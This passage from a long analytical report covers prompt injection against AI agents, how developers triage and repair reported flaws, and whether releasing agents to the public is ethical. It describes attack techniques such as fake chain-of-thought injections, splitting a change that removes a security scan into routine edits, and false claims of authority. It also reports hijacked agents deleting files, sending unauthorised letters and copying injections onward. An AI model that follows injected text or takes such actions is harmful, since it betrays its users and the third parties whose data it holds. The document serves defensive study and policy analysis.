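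This is a very rough estimate of the number of successful injections, and an even less reliable estimate of the number of crimes. Some injections may not be criminal, since a shop might plant instructions to make agents recommend its products. On the other hand, many agents may visit the same page, and each visit is another chance for the injection to work.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were also developing software to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection. Even an advertisement for a finished tool would not show that it works, since sellers of criminal software have good reason to exaggerate and a cheated buyer can hardly complain to the police. But a working tool lets people without much skill carry out the attack, as the instructions on Telegram did for Instagram.

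The demonstrations are often the most alarming evidence, but they only show what a capable attacker could do under test conditions. A criminal also has to make money from the attack. Ordinary phishing and stolen passwords still work, so many criminals may have had little reason to learn a new method when relatively few people gave agents access to anything valuable.

Known harm may be well below the real total. The Instagram attacks came to light partly because victims lost their accounts and strange messages appeared on well-known ones. If a hijacked agent forwards someone's tax documents, their account keeps working as usual. When a thief uses those documents months later, the victim has little reason to suspect an agent that once summarised their inbox. Police or a bank would probably record the case as ordinary identity theft.

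Even a company that discovers an attack may not disclose it. The total for Instagram became public through a breach notice to a state government, and OpenClaw has no operator to file one. Thefts of money are harder to hide because customers check their balances and banks investigate losses. Unreported harm is therefore more likely to be the copying of emails, documents and private messages, since their owners still have the originals and may never learn about the copies.

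## How reported flaws are fixed and what release teaches

When someone reports a flaw in an agent, the developer has to decide whether it is real, fix it and check that the fix works. Each step is harder than with ordinary software because an attack on a language model may work on one try and fail on the next.

### From report to retest

A researcher usually submits a description of the flaw with a proof of concept. The developer's staff then triage the report by deciding whether it falls within the programme's rules, how serious it is and who should deal with it. OpenAI has one bounty programme for conventional security flaws and opened another in March 2026 for harmful behaviour that may not count as a security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). The two teams can pass reports to each other. This matters for prompt injection because it can hijack an agent even when no software is broken, and a conventional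 security team might close such a report.

Next, staff try to reproduce the attack. OpenAI's newer programme accepts an agent hijacking only if it works at least 50% of the time. A threshold like this makes repairs easier to test. If a repair did nothing, an attack that had worked half the time would have only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures are fairly convincing evidence that the repair worked. For an attack that had worked 5% of the time, the developer would need 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

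But an attack that works 5% of the time is still worth fixing. The threshold spares staff from reports that are hard to check, but it also turns away some attacks that criminals could use on a large scale. It is also imprecise, since an attack that works half the time will fall short of five successes in ten tries 38% of the time.

Repairs can be quick, and OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in one business day. Checking a repair is harder, because rerunning the original attack is not conclusive. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a stored attack stops working, testers can't tell whether the weakness is gone or only that attack fails. Brave had this problem with Comet, where a flaw seemed to be fixed until further testing showed that it wasn't. A better retest varies the attack's wording, hiding place and goal, which takes longer.

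### Four kinds of repair

Developers have four main ways to respond to a working attack, and they often combine them.

| Repair | What it changes | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | The code around the model | Correcting how Gemini CLI checks commands | Other mistakes in the code |
| Change to permissions | What the agent may do, or may do without asking | Requiring approval before the agent sends an email | Harm through actions that are still allowed |
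| New filter | Which text reaches the model or leaves it | A classifier that looks for injections in incoming email | Attacks the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Retraining | How likely the model is to follow injected text | OpenAI's December 2025 update to Atlas | Attacks that still work on the new model |

A software patch or a change to permissions can stop an attack no matter what the attacker writes. Instagram lacked a check on email addresses that would have done this. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to deceive the worker now and then, so a separate system caps the refunds.

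ChatGPT has a similar protection called Safe Url. It checks whether the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url can presumably miss some cases too, but recognising private data before it is sent should be easier than recognising every trick an attacker might try on the agent.

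OpenAI concedes that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting one is as difficult as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, an identically worded request to send the payroll file to the accountants can be routine from the finance director but attempted theft from a stranger. Making the filter stricter also risks blocking honest messages. If it wrongly blocks 1% of them, someone who receives a hundred a day will lose about one a day.

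Retraining makes the model less likely to obey text that resembles the attacks in its training, but it doesn't make obeying impossible. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a class of attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which apparently imitates the model's own reasoning. The success rate of these attacks reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 and is below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained to resist prompt injections. That is a large improvement, but it is far from a guarantee, even against a kind of attack OpenAI has already identified.

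Usually, a fix stops one attack and a related one appears later. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* gives the example of ShadowLeak, a data theft attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that the security firm Radware disclosed in September 2025. OpenAI introduced protections against it, and Radware then found a successor, ZombieAgent. The new attack sent private data straight from OpenAI's servers, so it left no trace on the user's computer. It also planted entries in the assistant's long-term memory, which let it persist after the original conversation.

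### OpenAI's hardening of Atlas

The most detailed public account of a developer updating an agent to resist prompt injection is about Atlas. On 22 December 2025, two months after the launch, OpenAI announced that its internal testing had found a new class of attacks, and that in response it had retrained the model and strengthened the safeguards around it.

OpenAI had trained its automated attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding and so makes it more likely to repeat what worked. This suited the attacks OpenAI cared about, such as making the agent transfer money, because they take many steps and their success or failure is clear only at the end.

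The attacker could also test a draft injection in a simulator, which ran the agent against it and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used this record to revise the draft, and repeated the process several times before settling on a final version. Real attackers don't have this record, because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI is counting on this advantage, and on its computing power, to find attacks before criminals do.

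Most earlier automated attackers had only made a model produce certain words or take a single wrong action. OpenAI's attacker could steer the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. In the published example, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent's model on the attacks, prioritizing those that still worked, and rolled it out to every Atlas user. The records of successful attacks also showed where monitoring and other safeguards needed work. The post doesn't include success rates before and after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped. Infosecurity Magazine reported the puzzle attack on Atlas in June 2026, but LayerX had reported it to OpenAI in October 2025, before the update, so it doesn't show how well the update worked either.

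Even with the update, OpenAI wrote, prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder called the comparison misleading, and it does understate the problem in one respect. A scammer has to fool people who differ from one another, whereas an injection that works on one agent may work on every agent running the same model. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said that red teaming could catch obvious failures but that the underlying problem would remain until agents had clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow. OpenAI moved some way towards this view in March 2026, when it recommended designing agents so that a successful attack does limited damage.

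OpenAI also kept improving the attacker. The current version, GPT-Red, trains at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded for a successful attack, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting it and finishing their original task, so a defender gains nothing by refusing to do anything. OpenAI has used attackers of this kind to train every production model since GPT-5.3. Of the GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI classes as direct prompt injection, 0.05% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-Red is the attacker this model is best prepared for, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence with a near-perfect score can do badly against a new attacker.

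GPT-Red has also found new kinds of attack. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that some of GPT-Red's injections made an agent carry out the attacker's task and also copy the injection into an outgoing email or a file, where another agent might read it. In one example, an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack. All this happened in simulation, and OpenAI's examples show a single agent making a copy, not an attack spreading from agent to agent. OpenAI again responded with retraining, to make future models less likely to copy such text.

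### What release adds

In December, two months after Atlas's public release, OpenAI noticed that its own attacker used strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI could therefore have learned about these strategies without releasing Atlas.

OpenAI's results with GPT-Red support the same conclusion. OpenAI ran it on a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues had organised, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also attacked an AI agent that managed a working vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A simulation can therefore be good enough to find attacks that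 work on a live system, at least when the system is fairly simple.

This doesn't establish that release teaches nothing. OpenAI's attacker found things that outsiders had missed, but outsiders may equally have found things that it missed. The overlap between the two lists would be informative. If a developer finds a flaws, outsiders find b and m flaws are on both lists, the total number is roughly

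a × b / m

The overlap between the flaws a developer finds and those outsiders find can be used to estimate how many remain. Suppose the developer finds 40 flaws, outsiders find 30, and 12 are the same. The developer has found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40%, so its own 40 are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 100. Together the two groups know of 58, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes the groups search independently, but both tend to find the easy flaws, so the true total is probably higher. Developers seldom publish the overlap, so outsiders usually can't do this calculation for a real agent.

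Real use supplies some things that a laboratory lacks. Users connect agents to whatever apps they have, while a simulator contains only the apps and tasks its designers included. Claroc found Muse's exposed conversations by searching public records of web addresses, which an automated attacker that writes injections would probably not have searched. Real attackers also choose their own methods and targets. OpenAI looks for signs of their attacks and can use their tactics in training. A public product attracts far more testers than a company could hire. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

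But most of these benefits don't require millions of users. A few thousand researchers with dummy accounts could try the product in unfamiliar settings and report what they found. The exception is exposure to real attackers, who have little reason to target accounts that hold nothing worth stealing.

In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that OpenAI would close Atlas on 9 August and move its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's James Sun said the new features drew on lessons from users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser", though he may have meant lessons about design more than security. The desktop app has a built-in browser that can log into accounts and download files, and agents can also work in a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. Both browsers are new targets for prompt injection, so security lessons from Atlas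 are useful only if they apply to different software.

### How weaknesses recur

Mao and colleagues studied whether knowledge about one agent's weaknesses carries over to another. They built a team of AI agents that attacks other agents and records why each attack works. Before designing an attack, the team must write down its explanation and the evidence that would refute it. The team keeps the explanation only after at least three confirmations.

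In one example, an attacker asks a coding agent for six edits to a configuration file. Each edit is routine, but together they remove a security scan. The attack works because the agent judges each edit separately and overlooks their combined effect. A tester who knows this can write a new attack for a different file or product, while the six requests alone might stop working after any update.

The targets were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but they ran on models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, so the results don't measure the products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The team found 117 weaknesses in eight families. The largest family is false claims of authority, in which the attacker asserts ownership or permission and the agent doesn't check. It appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of agent, model and test. Some other families were much narrower, and fictional framing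 worked in only two of the combinations.

Many of the explanations also held for other models. On one set of tests, attacks based on another model's weaknesses succeeded on average 88% as often as attacks based on the target model's own. Moving between Claude Code and Codex lowered the success rate by only six to nine percentage points. Some pairs of models did worse than average. Attacks based on weaknesses found on MiniMax's model succeeded 43% of the time on Moonshot's, compared with 71% for attacks based on weaknesses found on Moonshot's model itself.

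Mao and colleagues' results suggest that developers who install a new model should expect many of the old weaknesses to survive in some form, and should test for those weaknesses as well as the old attacks. The researchers didn't follow one product through a series of updates, but a major update often replaces the model.

Knowing why an attack works also helps in fixing the flaw. The researchers wrote a repair for each family of attacks, such as checking authority before a privileged action or checking the combined effect of several steps. Together the repairs lowered the attack success rate by 41 percentage points, 14 more than the best general-purpose filter. But 37% of attacks still succeeded on Claude Code and 33% on Codex. In these tests the attacker was the user, typing requests over several turns, which is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection. The repairs might work better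 or worse against instructions hidden in an email.

### Where reporting breaks down

Fixing flaws this way depends on reports reaching someone who will act on them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the 2025 disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that make AI models, only 8% lacked a channel.

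Many policies also exclude whole categories of reports. Of the fourteen policies that took a position on prompt injection, ten accepted reports and four refused them. Three policies accepted jailbreak reports and eight refused them. The most common reasons for exclusion were that the report showed no real security impact, that the model was behaving as expected, or that staff couldn't reproduce the problem consistently. OpenAI excluded some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly".

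Some exclusions make sense, because a security team that accepted every report of an embarrassing chatbot answer would have little time for other work. Rejecting reports of flaws that developers can't fix is harder to accept, since it leaves them with the worst records of the flaws that last longest. OpenAI's newer bounty improves on this by accepting reports of reliable agent hijackings, even though nobody can fix the underlying weakness. For problems outside its listed categories, though, it still favours reports with specific steps for a repair.

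Developers also fix flaws without telling anyone. OpenAI didn't say when it fixed the flaws that researchers published in Atlas's first week, and Perplexity didn't say when it fixed Comet's screenshot flaw. Users can't tell whether they were exposed, or for how long. Salesforce did better with three flaws that let attackers use a poisoned web form to hijack its Agentforce agents and steal customer data. Cross reports that the company confirmed all three were fixed by 19 August 2026, and the security firm Zenity published them on 24 September.

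Ordinary software has a remedy for silent fixes. A flaw in a published program usually receives a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw and check whether their version has it. OpenClaw's flaws are easy to count because they have these numbers. Flaws in an agent that runs on a company's own servers are less likely to get one, because users have nothing to update and the company has little reason to request a number. Prompt injection is also hard to catalogue this way. An entry normally lists the versions a flaw affects, but retraining might only reduce how often an attack works, for example from 60% of the time to 4%.

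*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warns that AI companies' terms of service, written to stop misuse, also discourage honest safety research. Some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or take legal action if they test its models or publish what they find. A suspension alone can end the work, because testing a hosted agent requires an account.

### Safe harbour and shared reports

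The paper proposes that major developers give researchers a legal and technical safe harbour. Developers would promise not to take legal action against people who do good-faith research in the public interest, and not to suspend their accounts for it. Some companies instead offer special access to selected researchers. The paper considers this inadequate because such programmes are poorly funded, represent only part of the research community and depend on the company whose systems are being tested.

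Developers have adopted legal protection for researchers unevenly. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI but in only 18% of those that don't. Counting companies with no policy, about a fifth of the 264 offer safe harbour. Policies that mention AI are also more likely to promise a reply within a stated time (65% compared with 31%). Few of the policies that don't mention AI specify which laws apply. Most that raise the subject only require researchers to obey "all applicable laws", which is little help in working out whether a test is legal.

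A safe harbour also binds only the company that grants it. An attack on an agent often passes through other companies' services, as Brave's attack on Comet passed through Reddit and Gmail. OpenAI's bounty rules require researchers who test how its agents connect to outside tools to obey the terms of service of any third parties involved. A researcher with OpenAI's full permission could therefore still lose a Google account. Using dummy accounts reduces that loss, but the legal uncertainty remains.

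Another gap is that each company learns only about its own product, which proposals for shared reporting are meant to address. Piao and colleagues cite calls for a standard report format and for relays that would pass reports along the supply chain, for example from the maker of a model to the companies that build products on it. They also recall that researchers once told several vendors that a single attack using invisible characters worked on their language models. Most didn't fix it at the time, and LayerX's puzzle attack got a similar response.

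Some developers have built better channels for reporting flaws in their own products. Google has a separate programme for abuse of its AI products, and nine companies pay more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity. But each report still goes to only one company. When GPT-Red found self-copying injections on 27 June 2026, OpenAI waited 90 days, until 25 September, to publish the finding, which gave it time to prepare a defence. Unless OpenAI warned other developers privately, nobody tested their agents for the same weakness during those three months, except by coincidence.

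## Is it ethical to test agents on the public?

A developer learns something by releasing an agent to the public, but could learn much of it from a few thousand researchers using dummy accounts. Whether a public launch is ethical depends on how valuable the extra knowledge and the benefits to users are, and on who bears the risk.

### The case for releasing early

Under iterative deployment, a developer releases each system early and uses what happens to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the reasoning. The company once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing systems. On that view, developers could only practise for the jump by treating current systems with much more caution than their apparent power called for, which is why OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. The company now expects a long series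 of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and in that case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". People also get time to adapt. A flaw in an agent that orders groceries does less damage than the same flaw would years later in an agent that runs a company's accounts.

There is evidence that real use reveals flaws that tests miss. *LLMs beyond the lab* argues that people can learn things about language models from real use that they cannot learn from laboratory tests or forecasts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model saw failures that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

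Users benefit too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking the agent to brief you on client meetings in your calendar, or to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. These conveniences are small, but they add up over millions of people, and they could matter a great deal to someone whose disability makes websites hard to use. Delaying release denies them to everyone. OpenAI also expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. If it is right, a rule against releasing agents until somebody does would amount to a permanent ban.

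Finally, adults may take risks with their own affairs. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental" and would not yet use it for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information, according to PC Gamer. Someone who hears that warning and uses the agent anyway has a fair claim to be left alone.

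I think the argument about delay is the strongest of these, and the argument about learning is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI's example involved limited, monitored use by its own staff, so it supports small releases much better than large ones.

 

A larger release helps more in finding rare flaws than common ones. Suppose each user has a one in a thousand chance of running into a flaw in a given month, independently of the others. With 3,000 users, there is a 95% chance that at least one runs into it, and about three incidents are expected. A million users would almost certainly run into it, but they would suffer about 1,000 incidents. The larger release therefore adds five percentage points to the chance of discovery and nearly a thousand victims. If each user's chance is instead one in a million, 3,000 users have only a 0.3% chance of finding the flaw, while a million users have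 a 63% chance and suffer one incident on average.

A mass launch is therefore most useful for finding flaws that seldom hurt anyone. The calculation slightly understates how useful mass launches are, because criminals may ignore a product with 3,000 users. But it also assumes that somebody notices each incident, which makes mass launches look more useful than they are, since a hijacked agent may leave no sign.

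### What a user can agree to

The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent* quotes Altman's warning, in his launch message, that attackers might trick agents "in ways we can't predict". If OpenAI can't predict the attacks, its customers can't either, and it is hard to see how they could weigh the risk against the convenience of having an agent buy their groceries.

One reply is that people can knowingly accept an unknown risk. The first volunteers to take a new drug do so, and their consent is still considered valid. But an ethics committee reviews the risks of a drug trial on the volunteers' behalf, and researchers must tell volunteers what they do know. Agent developers usually disclose less than they know. Anthropic reported that 11.2% of test attacks on its Chrome extension succeeded even with added safeguards, whereas OpenAI gave no rates for its December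 2025 update to Atlas. A user who has seen Anthropic's figure can give better-informed consent, even though it doesn't show how often real attacks will occur.

Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it was reasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about such risks. OpenAI advised Atlas users to give the agent access to their accounts only for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites", and to avoid broad requests such as dealing with all their email. Willison objected that this advice delegates security decisions to users, which he called "an unfair burden to place on almost any user".

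The advice is harder to follow than it looks, because a trustworthy site can carry text from untrustworthy strangers. Most people would call Reddit and Gmail trusted sites, yet Brave's attack on Comet began with a comment on Reddit and took a login code from Gmail. Someone deciding whether to open a suspicious email at least has the email in front of them, but someone connecting an agent to an inbox has to guess how the agent will react to messages that nobody has written yet.

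One fair reply is that people already make security decisions every day and would have even less protection without the controls. Willison praised Atlas's logged-out mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's accounts, but he objects to relying on users for the rest of the protection. OpenAI's security chief compared the problem to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, when people had to learn responsible habits. Willison doubts that the average user ever learned them, and thinks phones are safer today because their makers tightly restrict what software can do.

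Warnings also compete with the advertising. Altman advised against using ChatGPT Agent with a lot of personal information on the same day that OpenAI's launch post suggested giving it a calendar full of client meetings. He also recommended granting the minimum access a task requires, which is good advice but limits what the agent can do. OpenAI acknowledged in its post on hardening Atlas that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps the user get more done.

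A warning helps users most when it appears as they are deciding what to do, states what they could lose and includes a safer way to do the task. The clearer warning that Meta planned for Muse after the September flaw may meet that standard. But even a perfect warning doesn't make the agent safer. It mainly changes who looks responsible afterwards, and The Decoder concludes that if sensitive data leaks from ChatGPT Agent, the user is responsible.

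Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, similarly complains that most developers disclaim responsibility by supplying agents "as-is", and that some call an agent a research preview while including it in their premium subscriptions. The label seems to let them benefit from an early launch while avoiding accountability. A developer can fairly answer that "preview" honestly describes an unfinished product, but that answer is much more convincing if the company also limits who can use the product and what it can do.

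### People who never agreed

Even if a user understands and accepts the risk, their inbox may contain a sister's medical news, a client's contract and a friend's new address, and none of these people agreed to it. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, reports the same worry about Muse, whose memory can include a user's friends, family and contacts, with no way for them to opt out. The Instagram users who lost their accounts to Meta's support assistant hadn't chosen to use an agent either.

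The best reply is that anyone who sends an email gives up control over it. The recipient may forward it, leave a printed copy on a train, or have a secretary read it, and many recipients have weak passwords. That is true, so agents add to an old risk. But a sender who trusts a friend's discretion hasn't agreed to let a company connect the friend's inbox to software that strangers can take over through a known weakness, one the friend probably couldn't explain.

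Asking everyone whose mail is in a user's inbox for permission would be impractical, and it would let any one of them stop the user from having an agent. Developers therefore can't rely on these people's consent and have to protect them in other ways, such as by limiting how much old mail an agent can read or where it can send information.

The gains and losses also fall unevenly. The developer gets subscriptions, publicity and data for the next version. Users get a useful agent, and most will never suffer an attack, so the exchange is good for many. But the few whose agents are hijacked bear the losses, along with their correspondents, who don't get the agent. Meta pays researchers who report prompt injections in Muse, but a victim whose hijacking shows up in the company's logs supplies similar information and has no claim on a reward.

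The burden also falls unevenly because the people who best understand the warnings are the most likely to wait. When Atlas came out, Willison wrote that he would not trust any such product until security researchers had given it "a very thorough beating". This is sensible, but someone has to use the product in the meantime, and more of that early risk falls on people who understand the warnings least.

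### Conditions for an experiment on society

Medicine has had rules for experiments on people since the 1940s. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) adapts them to new technology. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, and regards its introduction as an experiment on society even if no one intends it as one.

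Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, society depends on it and change is hard. Better forecasting only partly solves this, so van de Poel favours introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting. This is very close to iterative deployment, except that he attaches sixteen conditions.

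He derived them from three codes of research ethics: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American rules known as the Common Rule. He sorted the codes' requirements under four principles of medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating people justly). Then he rewrote them for technology, where the people affected are harder to identify and the risks may be unknown. He replaced individual consent with requirements that people are informed, that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment, and that those affected can influence it and withdraw from it.

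The table applies ten of the conditions to two imaginary releases of the same agent. In the first, a preview, the developer invites 1,000 adults, tells them the measured attack success rate and limits the agent to a short list of sites. In the second, a full launch, a million people sign up and connect their main email accounts from the first day. At the illustrative rate used earlier, the preview would lead to 10 hijacks a month and the launch to 10,000.

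| Condition | Capped preview | Mass launch |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable ways of learning come first | Met if thorough red teaming came first | Met only if a preview came first too |
| Monitoring that respects privacy | Staff can follow up each incident with the user | Good at spotting attack campaigns, but involves watching a million private accounts |
| Ability and willingness to stop | Easy | Just as easy technically, but costlier |
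| Containment of risk | Few users and few sites | Depends entirely on technical safeguards |
| Deliberate scaling up | Built in | Skipped |
| People are informed | Realistic for users, not for their correspondents | Relies on warnings that many users won't read |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Missing unless the law provides it | Missing unless the law provides it |
| Ability to withdraw | Users can; their correspondents can't | The same, with far more correspondents |
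| Fair distribution of risks and benefits | Volunteers run most of the risk and get the benefit | Many people run a risk they don't understand |
| Reversible harm, or compensation | Leaks are permanent, but the developer can easily compensate ten people | Leaks are permanent, and compensation is expensive |

The preview does better on most rows, mainly because it is small and its users know what they are doing. But it doesn't solve the problem of third parties. If each of the 1,000 inboxes contains messages from 300 people, the preview could expose messages from up to 300,000 people who have never heard of it.

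A defender of mass launches could object that the conditions are too strict, since no legislature approved the smartphone or the web browser, and few people would wish that companies had withheld them. But Van de Poel intends the conditions as duties that stronger reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. An agent's benefits could therefore outweigh the lack of legislative approval. They less easily excuse skipping a preview, because a preview would have delayed those benefits by a few months and taught the developer much of what it learned from the launch.

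*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the same framework to AI at work. Even the agent's own user can find it difficult to withdraw there, because employees may have little say over which tools their employer installs.

### Tesla's tests on public roads

The closest precedent is Tesla's testing of driver assistance. In October 2020, the company gave a beta version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to a small group of customers. The car's touchscreen warned that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", so drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* (2020) pointed out that the test also made other motorists, cyclists and pedestrians unwitting subjects.

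Tesla had alternatives to having customers test its software on public roads. The developers Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo told the magazine Consumer Reports that they tested on private tracks, used trained safety drivers, or did both. In Consumer Reports' *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, Bryan Reimer of MIT says that drivers may have some awareness of the added risk, but other road users "have not consented to take on this risk". Jake Fisher, the magazine's head of car testing, complained that customers were "paying to be test engineers".

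Stanford CIS (2021) developed that complaint into a legal argument. Under California's rules, the test driver of an autonomous vehicle, who need not be an employee, sits in the driver's seat, monitors the car and takes over if something goes wrong. Tesla asked its beta customers to do much the same, so the law arguably should treat them as test drivers. People who supervise an agent in their browser similarly monitor an experimental system and are supposed to intervene when it fails.

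People are bad at monitoring automated systems. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing a street near Phoenix, and investigators found that the person monitoring the car had been distracted. If someone can get distracted in a moving car, a user will surely get distracted while an agent fills in forms. Atlas has a "Watch Mode" that is supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks at something else. Willison compared it to a car that requires hands on the wheel. When he tried it on GitHub and a bank's website, the agent kept going after he switched to another application.

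Tesla's experience also shows how little the public may learn from a public test. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) cites 236 reported crashes involving the company's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had never connected to the systems. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much anyone can learn from partly blacked-out federal records.

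These counts don't include how far the cars drove, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate. A system that was switched on also didn't necessarily cause the crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

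The comparison with agents is imperfect. Cars kill people, while a hijacked agent usually loses people money or exposes their private information, so Tesla needed a stronger justification for testing in public. But a crash is obvious to everyone nearby, and American regulators require companies to report it, while a stolen email may go unnoticed. An attacker can also adapt to defeat a new version of the software, which road conditions don't do.

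### Competition as an excuse and as a cause

In early January 2025, OpenAI had no agent on the market, although Anthropic and Microsoft did. Landymore, in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI was holding back because of prompt injection. Some OpenAI employees were surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. Anthropic had acknowledged the danger but released its agent anyway, advising developers to isolate it from sensitive data.

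The story comes from employees of one company talking about a rival, and Anthropic's advice was aimed at developers, who can be expected to understand it better than ordinary consumers. Even so, OpenAI went on to release agents without solving the problem that had made it wait. Its first agent, Operator, came out later in January, followed by ChatGPT Agent in July and Atlas in October. OpenAI had improved its safeguards in the meantime, but its security chief still called prompt injection unsolved when Atlas was released.

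Competition is a plausible cause of early release. Suppose two companies would both prefer to wait six months and make their agents safer, but either would lose customers to the other if it waited alone. Each then does better by launching, whatever its rival does, and users get two less secure agents even if neither company is reckless.

Competition is much weaker as an excuse. A company that holds back can protect some people, even if others get a rival's agent instead. Some users would wait, and a launch by a company with hundreds of millions of existing customers reaches many people who would never have looked for an agent elsewhere. Every competitor could also argue that its users would just go to a rival, so if that argument excused one company it would excuse them all. Launching at once is also seldom the only way to compete. By August 2025 the two companies had swapped places, with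 Anthropic offering its Chrome extension as a limited preview two months before OpenAI released Atlas to the public. Muse still topped the American charts for free apps after Meta postponed it by about five months.

The competitive pressure is still real, and Joshi thinks it makes a voluntary halt unlikely. That is a good reason for a rule that binds every company equally, because then no company would fall behind its rivals by waiting.

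### Permission, consent and payment

Arguments about early release often conflate three questions: whether the developer was right to launch, whether users validly consented, and who should pay when something goes wrong. The answers can differ. An accountant might fully understand an agent's risks and connect it to an inbox full of clients' tax returns. The accountant's consent is valid, but it can't make the release permissible, because the clients carry most of the risk. An agent that only browses public pages without logging in could be fine to release even if nobody reads its terms, because so little can go wrong.

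People can consent to a risk without agreeing to bear the whole loss. The Declaration of Helsinki, for example, requires compensation and treatment for volunteers harmed by a medical trial, even if they signed a valid consent form.

A developer can still be partly to blame when a user is careless. In 2019, a driver in Florida was using Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025), but the jury put 33% of the blame on the company. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that a judge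 upheld the verdict in February 2026. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending. Whatever the appeal court decides about the law, the jury's division of blame makes moral sense, because the driver should have been watching the road and Tesla could foresee that some drivers wouldn't be.

The attacker who hijacks an agent is most to blame but can rarely be made to pay. Of the others involved, the developer has the strongest duty to compensate victims, because it chose the launch date, knew about the weakness and can spread the cost over all its customers. If 10,000 of a million users were hijacked each month and lost an average of $500 each, full compensation would cost $5 per user per month. A company that could afford this would have little excuse for leaving the victims to bear the loss. If it couldn't, and its customers wouldn't pay $5 more for the agent, the agent's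 benefits probably didn't justify the harm.

Compensation would still not reach many of the people harmed. A user who notices money missing from a bank account can file a claim, but a friend whose old emails leaked from that user's inbox may never find out.

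## Staged rollouts and limits on what early users' agents can do

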